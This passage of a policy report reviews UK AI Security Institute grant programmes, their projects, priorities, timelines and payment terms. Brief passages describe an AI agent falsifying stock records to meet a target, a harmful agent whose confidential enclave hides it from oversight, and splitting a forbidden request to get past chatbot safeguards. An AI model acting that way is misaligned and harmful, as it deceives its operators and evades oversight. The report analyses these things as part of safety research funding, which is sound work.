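Agents make this harder. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that most such systems protect a single chat session, not an agent that uses tools over many steps. When an agent in an enclave searches the web or books a flight, some data has to leave the enclave. The word "certified" can also mislead, because attestation confirms only which program is running, and a harmful agent could pass that check. Confidentiality might make a harmful agent harder to catch, because the cloud company could no longer see what the agent was doing.

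### Whether this is systemic safety

Several of these projects seem closer to making models safer than to what AISI meant by systemic safety, which is protecting the places where people use them. Oxford tests and certifies agents, which is close to AISI's own work. The King's team recommends that model developers use two of its three methods as checks before release. Edinburgh hopes to improve agents' behaviour, and Leeds rewrites their instructions.

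AISI's guide had invited research on agents, so the projects were eligible for funding, but that doesn't show that the label fits. A better argument for the label is that some harms can't be attributed to any single model. Each pricing agent in the game above did what its owner wanted, and a safety test of either one would have found nothing wrong. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) observes that even highly capable agents can end up with a bad result for everyone if the incentives are wrong. The remedy may then be a rule for the market or a limit on the use of a service, neither of which requires a change to the model.

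This is a convincing defence of the projects at King's and Edinburgh, and of the Leeds work on side effects. It is less convincing for the Oxford project, where the main danger is that someone takes over a single agent. The best defence of the Oxford project is that an agent consists of a model plus its tools and permissions, and the organisation using it controls much of that.

A practical way to tell systemic safety research from model safety research is to ask who could act on the findings without the developer's help. A cloud company could adopt Imperial's design, if chip makers supported it, and a phone company could test its own agents as Leeds did. A bank could use an Oxford certificate to decide which payments to leave to an agent. If the only way to act on a finding is to retrain the model, the research is model safety, which AISI already had a large technical staff to do. The £200,000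 would then have been better spent on a subject that nobody at the institute was studying.

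## Projects on workplaces, public services and accidents

Five of the 20 projects concern the work of union representatives, planning officers, robot operators and safety inspectors, who can all reduce the risks of AI without retraining a model. The King's College London project has produced a training simulator, which a company is now turning into courses. Little is public about the other four beyond their plans, methods and events. No union, council or regulator is known to have adopted training, guidance or a tool from any of the five.

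### Underwater robots and their operators

Energy companies inspect the underwater parts of offshore wind farms with remotely operated vehicles, robots with cameras and a cable to the surface. As AI takes over the steering, human operators move to supervising several machines. They must still step in during an emergency, but they get less practice at steering, so their skills may fade. Caitlin Bentley, who lectures in AI education, set out to prevent this loss of skill, according to King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025). Her partners were SeaBot Maritime, which trains people to operate autonomous vessels, and the manufacturer Frontier Robotics.

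The team planned simulated challenges and courses to help experienced operators keep their skills and to help newcomers, perhaps including people who cannot work at sea, qualify sooner. The team also thought the research might justify shortening qualifications that now take decades of training or experience. These aims conflict somewhat. A newcomer may supervise a routine inspection as well as a veteran does, but the veteran's experience matters most in rare failures, which are also the hardest to test.

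The simulator appeared in March 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, Frontier Robotics Deliver Human-AI Autonomous Training Platform* (2026). GRi Simulations adapted its ROV software to reproduce the inspection of an offshore wind farm. Trainees look for corrosion, marine growth, damaged cables and damaged anodes (metal blocks that protect steel from rust). The software places these faults at random so that trainees can't memorise them. Trainers can strengthen the current, make the water murkier, disable a camera or make the autopilot deteriorate until the trainee has to take over. Frontier Robotics connected its navigation software, which it had previously tried in small tanks, so the simulator can test the software as well as the operator.

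SeaBot is developing the commercial courses. Its chief executive, Gordon Meadow, claims in Ocean News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, and Frontier Robotics Take Center Stage* that the partners have shown for the first time that one operator can safely oversee several ROVs. He gives no figures for operators, missions or mistakes to support this, and his company will sell the training.

To see why the number of machines matters, suppose each ROV needs its operator's full attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how long at least two would need it at once during an eight-hour shift.

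| ROVs per operator | Time when two or more need attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 27 minutes |

Going from four machines to eight roughly quadruples the time when the operator can't keep up. The real figure could be higher, because a storm or a faulty software update would affect every machine at once. Trainees should therefore practise handling several failures at the same time.

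*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that simulators for remote ship operators include poor sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. Marine Technology News reports that the King's simulator includes camera failures and emergency takeovers, but does not mention delayed communications.

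Maritime professionals share Bentley's concern. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed them about collision avoidance and found that they valued AI's support but worried about relying on it too much and losing expertise. The University of York's *Autonomous maritime safety* criticises current rules for expecting operators to catch a system's mistakes while doing too little to help them oversee it.

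Whether the simulator preserves skill is still an open question. The team could test this by measuring how well experienced pilots steer by hand before and after several months of supervising AI, with only half of them training in the simulator. If the other half got noticeably worse than those who trained, that would show the training helps. No such trial has come to light, and a one-year grant left little time for one.

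### Monitoring by union representatives

Loss of skill can happen in offices as well as at sea, and colleagues may notice it before a manager does. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary, *Work for AI Safety*, studies how workers can identify and respond to such risks. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*, the project's postdoctoral researcher works on this with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC). The union leaders help design methods for monitoring AI at work, which the team intends to turn into guidance for frontline workers. The AI Security Institute also announced that one project would develop AI risk training for union workers, probably this one. No finished guidance or course has been found.

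The TUC is a sensible partner. Its 47 member unions represent 5.3 million people, according to its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). If scheduling software gradually raised the pace of work in 40 warehouses, each manager might see only a few complaints, but a union that recorded them all in the same way could see the pattern.

Union representatives already had a guide, IFOW's *GWAIA* (2024), which the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, developed for the TUC and published in June 2024. It prepares representatives to assess an algorithm's effects on work, agree measures to reduce the risks, and keep monitoring the algorithm afterwards. Queen Mary's guidance would therefore need to offer something more, such as a way to combine reports from many workplaces.

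It could also draw on research about which harms to look for. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts the risks of AI agents at work into 15 categories. It associates automation mainly with harm to the organisation, such as financial losses, and AI assistance mainly with harm to workers, including loss of skill. A representative who asks only whether AI will replace anyone could miss the harm to workers who are assisted by it.

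The TUC looks less far ahead than AISI did in its call. Mary Towers, who leads the TUC's work on AI in managing people, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that defining frontier AI was "quite a distant and technical question" for unions, which care about AI's present effects. This difference matters less than it seems, because representatives who get used to reporting problems with current software will be better prepared for future AI agents.

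Hiring took up some of the project's year. The job advert, Queen Mary University of London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Work for AI Safety* (2025), went online on 24 February, almost three weeks after winners were due to be ready to start, and the application deadline was 10 March. The post had funding until February 2026, so even a candidate who could start immediately would have had less than a year.

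### Fifty documents for local councils

Councils in England have plenty of advice on AI. According to the University of Cambridge, the government published around 50 guidelines, frameworks and policy documents on the responsible use of AI in the public sector between 2018 and 2024. Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong, a member of the Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin team, says the documents don't explain how to put their principles into practice.

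For example, a planning officer might ask a language model to summarise 300 public comments on a housing scheme. If a document merely calls for transparency and accountability, she has to work out for herself whether she must tell the people who commented, who should compare the summary with the originals, and whether the council can still rely on its decision if the model leaves out the only comment about flooding.

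The team planned to analyse the government's documents, find out whether councils knew about them and thought them relevant to urban planning, and study cases of councils using generative AI for planning. It would then write its own framework. The part about awareness may be the most useful. A 51st general framework would be of little use to council officers. If they have never heard of the documents, the government should publish fewer and promote them better. If they have read them but can't apply them, they need worked examples.

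These three studies have no known results, but members of the team helped to organise a conference in Cambridge on 19 November 2025. According to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction's *AI on the Frontline*, speakers discussed how English councils turn AI ethics into duties and procedures, and participants worked through a scenario about social care. They stressed thorough planning, clear guidance, enough staff and skills, and continuous monitoring. This advice is sensible but general, and councils already have advice like it. The centre's account doesn't mention the AISI grant, and the team had other funding for related research, so the conference may not have been an output of the grant.

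### AI on hazardous sites

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can put research into practice more directly than a university, because it regulates many of the workplaces concerned. Its project with Emlyn Square, SAFEHAZ, is about sites such as chemical plants, where a mistake could cause an explosion or a toxic release. HSE reports on its website that, with AISI's support, it has examined how AI affects safety at such sites. This research, which it calls *Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications*, is presumably SAFEHAZ. HSE doesn't give the findings there or describe who took part.

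British law already covers AI at work. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals without prescribing methods, so an employer who introduces AI that could endanger staff must assess the risk and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Employers mostly lack an agreed idea of what makes a good AI risk assessment. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies. It also plans to study "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a machine) in major hazard industries. SAFEHAZ may well have influenced these plans, although HSE does not attribute either to the grant.

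HSE has separately collected about 250 examples of AI use in the industries it regulates, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. The uses include maintenance, safety management, monitoring workers, and controlling machinery and process plant. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how HSE's scientists gathered such examples, partly from HSE's own staff. The collection isn't a random sample, so it shows what employers are trying but not how common each use is.

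One of these scientists, Chambers (2025), has also sketched how an employer might assess AI by adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established method in the chemical industry. The sketch comes from a presentation that does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. In a HAZOP, engineers go through a design part by part and use standard words, such as "more", "less" and "none", to think of ways each part could depart from its intended behaviour. They then list the causes, consequences, safeguards and further action for each departure.

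In Chambers's example of "misinterpretation" by an AI system, a driverless factory vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, because of glare or a badly calibrated sensor, and could hit a person. The existing safeguards include an emergency stop button and a remote operator who can take over. Chambers recommends checking the sensor data as the vehicle moves and testing the vehicle in all likely environments.

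The method can catch a problem such as reflective floors only if a participant thinks of it. People usually learn about unforeseen failures from accidents, so it matters how well they investigate those accidents.

### Learning from an accident

Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham aims to develop processes for investigating and learning from AI incidents with systemic causes or effects. The sources found for this report give only its title and AISI's brief description of the theme, with no methods, participants or results.

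Aviation is the usual model. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks into serious accidents to prevent others, and international rules forbid it to use its investigations to apportion blame. It is separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too. Investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened, and look for causes in the design, maintenance and training as well as the pilot's actions. They publish a report with recommendations, which the recipients must respond to but may reject.

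AI has nothing comparable. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that databases of AI incidents cover many industries and have no investigators, so they rely mainly on media reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating it from liability and creating independent investigation bodies, as aviation does.

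Suppose Chambers's vehicle hits a rack in a warehouse and narrowly misses a worker. With invented details, an investigation on the aviation model might go like this:

1. The warehouse reports the near miss. Its staff speak openly, because the rules prevent anyone from using their statements to punish them.
2. Investigators copy the sensor records, the calibration log and the exact version of the software before the supplier's next update replaces it.
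3. They reconstruct the last ten seconds. The vehicle treated the floor ahead as open space and sped up. The remote operator was watching nine vehicles and noticed the alert too late.
4. They look further back. Two weeks earlier, a contractor had sealed the floor with a glossy coating. Nobody reassessed the vehicle, because the warehouse didn't count a new coating as a safety change. The manufacturer had tested the vehicle only on matt floors.
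5. They run the same software on the glossy floor with the lights on and off, using both the old sensor and a newly calibrated one. The vehicle fails only with the lights on, whichever sensor it has, so the cause is glare.
6. They ask the manufacturer to test reflective floors and warn its other customers, and the warehouse to treat coatings as safety changes and give each operator fewer vehicles. They publish the report and check a year later who has acted on it.

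Without an investigation, the manager might have recalibrated the sensor, which would not have helped, or told the operator to pay more attention. Even if he had correctly blamed the floor and put down mats, the same software would have misread glossy floors in other warehouses. The near miss would probably not have reached an incident database, since journalists rarely report accidents in which nobody is hurt.

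Aviation's system would be hard to copy in full. Airliners must carry recorders, but a company that uses AI may keep few logs and have no right to inspect its supplier's model. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the experiment in the fifth step might give only a probability. AI mistakes are so common that investigators would have to choose a small fraction to investigate, perhaps those that could recur at many sites.

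It is also unclear who should investigate. HSE has the expertise for workplaces, but it also prosecutes employers, which gives them a reason to say as little as possible. A separate body would avoid this conflict but would need specialists in many industries. Meanwhile, HSE plans to consult on changing the regulations under which employers report injuries and dangerous occurrences, and on a digital reporting service. A cheaper first step would be to add a question to the form about whether AI was involved, which would give Britain a rough count of such incidents and help investigators decide where to look.

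### From one workplace to a whole society

Most of these projects rely on workshops, case studies or a single simulated workplace. Such small studies may not tell us much about risks to a whole society. Suppose one council in ten has a certain problem. A team that studied four councils at random would miss the problem about two times in three. If it found the problem in one of them, it might wrongly conclude that a quarter of councils had it. Real case studies are less reliable than random samples, because the councils that volunteer are probably those most interested in AI.

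Oti-Sarpong justifies the Cambridge project by arguing that the national documents neglect the people and institutions around AI, so researchers need to see how councils apply ethical principles in practice. The AI Security Institute also said when it opened the call that research on risks in a sector requires understanding the sector's human and social side.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI from aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, and warns of constant rush, misaligned incentives and symbolic compliance. A questionnaire would easily miss symbolic compliance, because a council can fill in every form and ignore the answers. Workshops can draw attention to harms that nobody is measuring yet. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) used five workshops to develop a framework for detecting AI's harm to workers before obvious symptoms appear.

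The reply is convincing about causes but not about how common a problem is. Whether one case tells us about others depends mainly on what they share. An air accident investigation covers a single case, but it can protect thousands of passengers because other aircraft have the same part. The warehouse accident matters for the same reason, and a gap in the government's guidance could affect every council in England. A problem caused by one bad manager tells us much less about other cases.

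Researchers who find a shared cause should count how often it occurs. The TUC could do this fairly cheaply for workplaces by asking representatives in all its unions the same few questions. Neff's team already has the contacts.

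## The Challenge Fund of 2025 and the planned second phase

AISI opened its second competition, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, a month after the first 20 teams were due to be ready to start. The fund had £5 million for research on AI security and safety, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI ran it on behalf of DSIT and took applications through the government's grants website.

The AI Security Institute's original call, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), invited applications from researchers at universities, research bodies and non-profit organisations in any country. The systemic grants had allowed companies to lead projects but limited partners abroad to 30 per cent of the money. Under the Challenge Fund, researchers abroad could lead a project and receive the whole grant, but a company such as Newton's Tree, which won a systemic grant for its work on language models in hospitals, could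 not apply in its own name.

The government listed the fund on Contracts Finder (2025), its database of public contracts, as suitable for small and medium-sized companies but unsuitable for voluntary and community organisations. This was confusing because the fund was designed partly for charities, and a charity that relied on the listing would have ignored it.

Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. The rule is sensible for public money but hard to check, because almost any researcher can say that a project depends on the next grant. The King's College London team that studies cooperation among AI agents, for example, had begun its research with other funders' money. Under the Challenge Fund's rule, it would have needed to show what a new grant would add. It probably could have, because extending the research from two players to hundreds required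 a new study.

### The four priority areas

*AISI Challenge Fund*, an entry on the research funding listing service Research Connect, gives the fund's four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

- Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse to help with a cyber-attack. Research in this area looks at how attackers get round them and how to make that harder.
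- Control means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it attempts to, for instance by letting people monitor it and step in.
- Alignment means designing AI systems that don't attempt harmful actions in the first place.
- Societal resilience is the ability of institutions, services and the public to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. The UK government was concerned about failures and misuse in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids.

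The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for a later programme, distinguishes control (how to stop a system that may attempt something dangerous) from alignment (how to build one that won't).

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs. A safeguard would prevent a thief from talking the agent into ordering extra opioids. Control might be a separate program that blocks any unusually large order until a pharmacist approves it. Alignment research would try to produce an agent that doesn't falsify stock records to meet a target. Societal resilience would require staff who could order drugs by hand if the agent failed, and a supplier that could cope if 50 hospitals had to do so on the same morning.

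Of these four areas, only societal resilience is systemic safety in the sense that AISI had explained to applicants in 2024. The other three concern the AI system or the controls around it, which AISI's own staff already studied. AISI did not announce a split of the £5 million between the areas. An equal split would have given societal resilience £1.25 million, less than a third of the total for the first 20 systemic projects.

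### What changed in June

Three months after the launch, AISI revised the fund in response to complaints from possible applicants. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced updated priority areas, guidance on costs and a change from payment at the end of a project to monthly payment. AISI also held another webinar on 12 June for its research teams to explain what they wanted to fund.

The new priorities followed AISI's own research agenda more closely. AISI didn't list the changes in its announcement, so a researcher who had applied in March would have had to compare the two versions to find them. Unsuccessful applicants could apply again.

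At the same time, AISI relaxed the wording of the call. In March it had asked for proposals that addressed its priority areas, although it would consider other subjects. The revised call on its grants page asks for research within AISI's remit and "particularly" welcomes the priority areas. This gave applicants more freedom in theory, but anyone who wants £200,000 will still study the list of priorities, which had moved closer to what AISI was already doing.

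AISI is more likely to use a project's results if the project closely follows AISI's research agenda. For example, if AISI staff are testing whether safeguards work in English, a university could test them in Swahili and Bengali, and AISI could add those tests to its own. But an outside team is most valuable when it notices something AISI has missed, and AISI's agenda is a poor guide to what that might be.

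AISI admitted that budgets had been a common source of confusion, and its cost guidance explained which costs were eligible and how to present them. Applicants needed this guidance mainly for the full application, but could also use it for the rough budget in their expression of interest, the short first-stage form.

The fund was open to applicants worldwide, whose institutions budget for research in different ways. British universities calculate a project's full economic cost, while American universities generally add a percentage to the direct costs of research to pay for buildings and administration. If a university adds 55 per cent and AISI accepts that rate, a £200,000 grant leaves £129,000 for the research itself. A small charity in a rented room might add 10 per cent and have £182,000 left. Without common rules, AISI could easily have compared two budgets of the same size that paid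 for very different amounts of work.

### How a research sponsor shapes an application

All applicants first submitted a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest. AISI then paired each shortlisted applicant with a research sponsor, a member of its staff who helped refine the proposal and complete the full application. The revised rules allowed about two weeks for this, depending on how much needed changing. The teams AISI then chose to fund had to attend regular progress meetings and report against targets.

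A sponsor can improve a proposal in ways that an outside reviewer can't. Suppose a team wants to find out whether people can defeat a chatbot's safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into several harmless ones. The sponsor may know that AISI tried this on several models last year, and suggest that the team test a defence instead. The team avoids spending six months repeating that work, and AISI gets a result it can use in its tests. Reviewers in the systemic competition scored each application once, so they could at most have given the original proposal a lower score.

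The help may also make the competition fairer. A large university has grants staff who know how to write for a government funder. A charity with four employees usually doesn't, so two weeks with somebody who knows what AISI needs might help it more. But only shortlisted applicants get this help, so a good idea can still be rejected because of a clumsy expression of interest.

The loss of independence is harder to see because nobody has to give an order. If the Toronto team wanted to examine whether AISI's safety tests predict how people misuse a model after its release, the sponsor might sincerely tell the team that another subject is more urgent. The team has two weeks and wants the money, so it will probably switch to that subject. AISI would then receive fewer studies that might embarrass it, without rejecting any.

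One sponsor who steers one project towards a favourite method does little damage, but if 20 sponsors share the same view of which risks matter, 20 projects may neglect the same risk. AISI started the systemic programme to hear from people outside its usual circle, and outsiders helped choose the projects. AISI mentions no outside reviewers for the Challenge Fund on its grants page.

AISI doesn't make clear on its grants page whether the sponsor also has a say in the decision. If so, applicants can hardly refuse the sponsor's suggestions, and the sponsor has a reason to support a proposal that he or she helped to write. For the later Alignment Project, AISI published *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which includes an entry for applicants with a concern about their sponsor, so AISI at least recognised that the relationship could go wrong.

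On balance, sponsors are a good idea for research on safeguards, control and alignment, where AISI's staff know more than most applicants and want results they can apply quickly. They make less sense for research on societal resilience. A nurse who has watched colleagues use a chatbot knows things about its use on a ward that a machine-learning researcher in Whitehall doesn't, and a sponsor could easily shift the focus of her study to the chatbot itself. AISI could have kept most of the benefit by barring sponsors from the final decision and adding a second adviser from the relevant sector.

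### How many grants, and to whom

If the whole £5 million went to grants, AISI could make 25 at the maximum of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. At an average of £125,000, halfway between the two, it could make 40.

The fund was never likely to make close to 100 grants. Each grant needs a sponsor, an agreement and a series of progress meetings, and AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, so 100 grants would have meant almost one for each of them. Researchers also tend to ask for sums close to the limit, which leaves money for fewer grants.

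In its June update, AISI reported more than a hundred applications. If each asked for £200,000, the requests totalled over £20 million, and AISI could fund at most a quarter of them. That was a much better chance than in the systemic competition, where at most 6.7 per cent succeeded, though more applications presumably arrived after June.

Research Connect gave no closing date for the fund, which suggests that it was open-ended at first. On 3 July 2025 the government put a second notice on Contracts Finder, with a deadline of 1 August. AISI would have had little reason to advertise again if it had already promised most of the £5 million, so a good part of the money was probably still available.

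The UK government said at the launch that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. No official list of winners has been found, nor any university announcement or research paper that credits the fund. There are therefore no confirmed awards to tabulate by institution, subject and sum, as there were for the systemic grants.

The two notices on Contracts Finder name no recipient, even though both were edited on 27 October 2025, almost three months after the deadline. Both give 1 April 2026 as the contract's start date and end date, so the date is probably a placeholder.

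AISI may still have funded some projects, since papers often appear a year or more after a grant begins and a university may not issue a press release about £80,000. But several universities publicised their Systemic Safety Grants within months. If the Challenge Fund had made 25 or more awards, at least a few winners would probably have mentioned them somewhere easy to find. The lack of such mentions is weak evidence that there were fewer.

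Limited evidence suggests that AISI at least reached some decisions. Its answers to questions about the Alignment Project, last revised on 13 August 2025, cover whether unsuccessful applicants to the Challenge Fund could reuse their applications, so AISI had apparently rejected some applicants by then or soon expected to.

Official spending records could settle the matter, but the most obvious source, the list of individual payments above £25,000 that each government department publishes, may omit many of the grants. A £200,000 grant paid in 12 equal monthly instalments of about £16,700 would not appear, although the same grant paid over six months, at about £33,300 a month, should. The government's register of grants is a more promising source, and anyone may ask DSIT for a list under the Freedom of Information Act.

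Until somebody obtains such a list, the public won't know how many grants AISI made, which of the four areas they supported, how much of the £5 million it spent or how much went abroad. AISI may have a good reason to withhold some project titles, since a project on defeating safeguards could attract people who want to misuse its results. That wouldn't justify withholding the number of grants or the total spent.

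### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed, AISI launched a larger programme. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) describes a global fund of over £15 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI and its partners would consider larger ones. Companies could apply this time. AISI kept research sponsors and also offered teams an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout a project.

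By 20 February 2026 the sum had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. On that day ministers announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, and AISI tests OpenAI's models, so applicants may fairly ask whether the company influences which projects are chosen.

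The Alignment Project covers alignment and control, two of the Challenge Fund's four priority areas. That may explain why AISI closed the smaller fund when it did. AISI may also have moved some of the unspent money to the Alignment Project, though nothing published so far shows this. Researchers working on safeguards and societal resilience got no comparable programme.

| | Systemic grants, Phase 1 | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
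|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Budget | £4 million | £5 million | £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of grant | up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, or more |
| Who could lead | British organisations, including companies | universities, research bodies and non-profits in any country | universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
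| Subject | the systems around AI | safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | alignment and control |
| Projects announced | 20 | none found | 60 |

When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 projects, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. In the meantime, it listed applications as closed on its research priorities page.

### What happened to Phase 2

In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants for Systemic Safety Grants that the programme would have two phases, and that the results of the first would guide its funding decisions in the second. It gave no date for Phase 2 but promised more information later on how to apply. After Phase 1, £4.5 million of the £8.5 million that the UK government had promised remained for further phases.

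The AI Security Institute was saying less about the promised second phase by the time it announced the 20 winners. It still called their awards seed grants, which implies that further work should follow. But when it described the next steps, it wrote about the projects' 12 months of research and didn't mention another round.

In April 2026 AISI's grants page listed no open call for systemic research, only a notice that the application window had closed and the 20 projects were under way. The page could have omitted a new call, because nobody had updated it for about ten months. It still carried an invitation to the June 2025 webinar, and the projects it described as under way should already have finished.

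However, no announcement of Phase 2 has been found elsewhere, nor has a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about it. AISI may have invited some of the 20 teams to apply for more money without a public call, but none of them appears to have said so.

The delay was reasonable for the first year. AISI couldn't use the results of Phase 1 to choose the next projects until the 20 teams finished, which they were due to do around February 2026. It would then have needed time to read their final reports. But by October 2026 about eight months had passed, long enough to publish at least a date or a decision not to go ahead.

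The change of government doesn't explain the delay. Michelle Donelan announced the £8.5 million on the day Rishi Sunak called the general election that his party lost, but Labour ministers repeated the figure in October and opened Phase 1.

The wording of the promise may be a better explanation. Ministers had offered "up to" £8.5 million, so they could spend less without technically breaking their word. Parliament also approves departments' budgets year by year, and a department can't automatically keep unspent money for a later project. The £4.5 million had therefore probably never been set aside, and DSIT would have had to find it in its budget for 2025 or 2026, in competition with AISI's other plans.

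One of those plans was the Challenge Fund. DSIT could have used part of the missing £4.5 million to pay for it, but ministers never said so, and they presented the fund as a new programme with its own budget. The missing money could not have covered the whole fund, because £4 million for Phase 1 and £5 million for the Challenge Fund come to £9 million, which is more than the planned budget for the systemic programme.

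Even if it did, researchers waiting for Phase 2 would have gained little. The Challenge Fund's grants were no larger than those they already had, and three of its four priorities were unrelated to their work. The Alignment Project's grants were large enough, but a team that studies how councils use AI would have struggled to present its work as alignment research. Teams that study games between AI agents would have had a better chance.

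£4.5 million would have paid for ten projects at £450,000 each, the Alignment Project's average. Half of the first 20 teams could have continued, with enough money to test a remedy properly. The King's team with the underwater robots, for example, could have run a trial to see whether its simulator keeps operators' skills from fading.

AISI may have stopped because the first results were disappointing, or because it decided that alignment research had become more urgent as models improved. Either reason would be defensible, and if the results were disappointing, other funders considering similar work would benefit from knowing. A backbench MP could use a written question to find out from DSIT how much of the £8.5 million it has spent and whether it still intends to spend the rest.

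## How fast the money moved

In May 2024 the government called the systemic programme "fast grants", but the call for applications did not open for another 146 days. AISI planned to start the projects only 71 days after the deadline, a period that included Christmas. The Challenge Fund, by contrast, opened on the day ministers announced it, but its original rules allowed up to 30 weeks to decide on an application.

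The table separates what AISI and the government planned from what happened. A dash means that no separate date is known.

| Stage | Systemic grants, planned | Systemic grants, actual | Challenge Fund, planned at launch | Challenge Fund, revised plan | Challenge Fund, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | – | 22 May 2024 | – | – | 5 March 2025 |
| Call opens | 15 October 2024 | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | – | 5 March 2025 |
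| Call closes | 26 November 2024 | 26 November 2024 | – | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| First review | 28 November to 5 December | – | up to 12 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks | – |
| Detailed budget or full application | by 9 January 2025 | – | 4 to 6 weeks | about 2 weeks | – |
| Final decision | mid-January 2025 | by 24 February for at least one project | up to 12 weeks | 4 weeks | – |
| Projects start | 5 February 2025 | probably February or early March | within 4 weeks of signing | – | – |
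| Winners published | end of January 2025 | 3 April 2025 | by 28 May 2025 | – | no list found |

### When the systemic projects started

The plan for the systemic grants covered 259 days: 146 before the call opened, 42 while it was open and 71 from the deadline to the start. More than half of that time came before anyone could submit a proposal. The general election explains some of this, since the campaign took six weeks and the new ministers presumably wanted to look at the programme before launching it. AISI also had no existing grant scheme to adapt, so it had to set up its first. UKRI prefers to steer its existing schemes towards a new government priority because this can be quicker than creating a new one, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

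AISI published the winners on 3 April 2025, 57 days after the planned start, but most of the projects had probably begun by then. AISI described the 20 projects as already "in the delivery period" on an early version of its grants page. It probably wrote that page before 11 March, because the page includes an invitation to a webinar on that date. The invitation could have been out of date, but AISI must have written the page before it changed the Challenge Fund's payment terms in June.

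Queen Mary advertised a post on 24 February, 90 days after the deadline, so it must have known by then that it had won. The post's end date of February 2026 also fits a grant that started on time. The AI Security Institute wrote in its April announcement that the research would take place over "the next 12 months", which would fit a later start, but it may only have been repeating the length of the grants.

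### Twelve weeks, or thirty

Under the Challenge Fund's launch terms, AISI had up to 12 weeks to consider an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants typically spent four to six weeks on the full application, and AISI had another 12 weeks to decide. Someone who applied on the first day, 5 March 2025, might have heard about the shortlist on 28 May and received a final decision between 17 September and 1 October. The project would have started within four weeks of both sides signing the agreement.

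In its press release, however, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the opening, a deadline that also fell on 28 May. It had apparently mistaken the first stage's time limit for that of the whole competition. A researcher who trusted the press release could have planned to hire someone in June, even though AISI's rules allowed it to wait until the autumn.

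The AI Security Institute had announced no winners by 28 May. Its June update mentioned no awards but included an acknowledgement that potential applicants had asked for a faster process. The revised timetable on its grants page allowed two to four weeks for the expression of interest, about two for the full application and four for the decision. The total was therefore eight to ten weeks, instead of the previous 28 to 30.

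Under the new timetable, anyone who applied on the last day, 1 August, should have had a decision by 10 October. Whether AISI met this target is unknown.

The revised limits were realistic while applications arrived steadily. About a hundred came in the first three months, or roughly eight a week. But many people wait for a deadline before applying. If 150 applications had arrived in the last week of July and two members of staff had spent an hour each on every one, the first stage would have taken 300 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for four people. AISI also had to decide on early applications without knowing what would come later. It may have delayed decisions on some good ones in case better ones arrived, although the revised timetable was supposed to prevent that.

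The systemic grants took 170 days from the opening of the call to the published list. AISI's later Alignment Project took 204 days from its launch to the announcement of its first 60 projects on 19 February 2026, a respectable time given that it had three times as many winners and much larger grants.

### Payment at the end and payment every month

When the Challenge Fund launched, the AI Security Institute (AISI) intended to pay for each project after it had finished and AISI had approved a final evaluation report. AISI would consider part payments at agreed milestones case by case. A charity that needed part payments couldn't count on them, and might not have found out whether it would get them until it had spent months applying.

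In June AISI switched to monthly payment in arrears, where the recipient pays each month's costs and AISI then reimburses them. AISI said it wanted to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. The switch changes how much money recipients have to find before they are reimbursed, but not the total they receive.

Suppose a grant covers the full £120,000 cost of a 12-month project, which is billed £10,000 on the last day of each month. Under the original terms, AISI takes two months to approve the final report and pays at the end of month 14. Under the revised terms, it reimburses each bill one month after it falls due. The table shows how much the recipient has spent and not yet got back, just before AISI makes any payment due that day.

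| End of month | Payment at the end | Monthly payment in arrears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 4 | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| 8 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| 12 | £120,000 | £20,000 |
| 13 | £120,000 | £10,000 |
| 14 | £120,000 | nothing |

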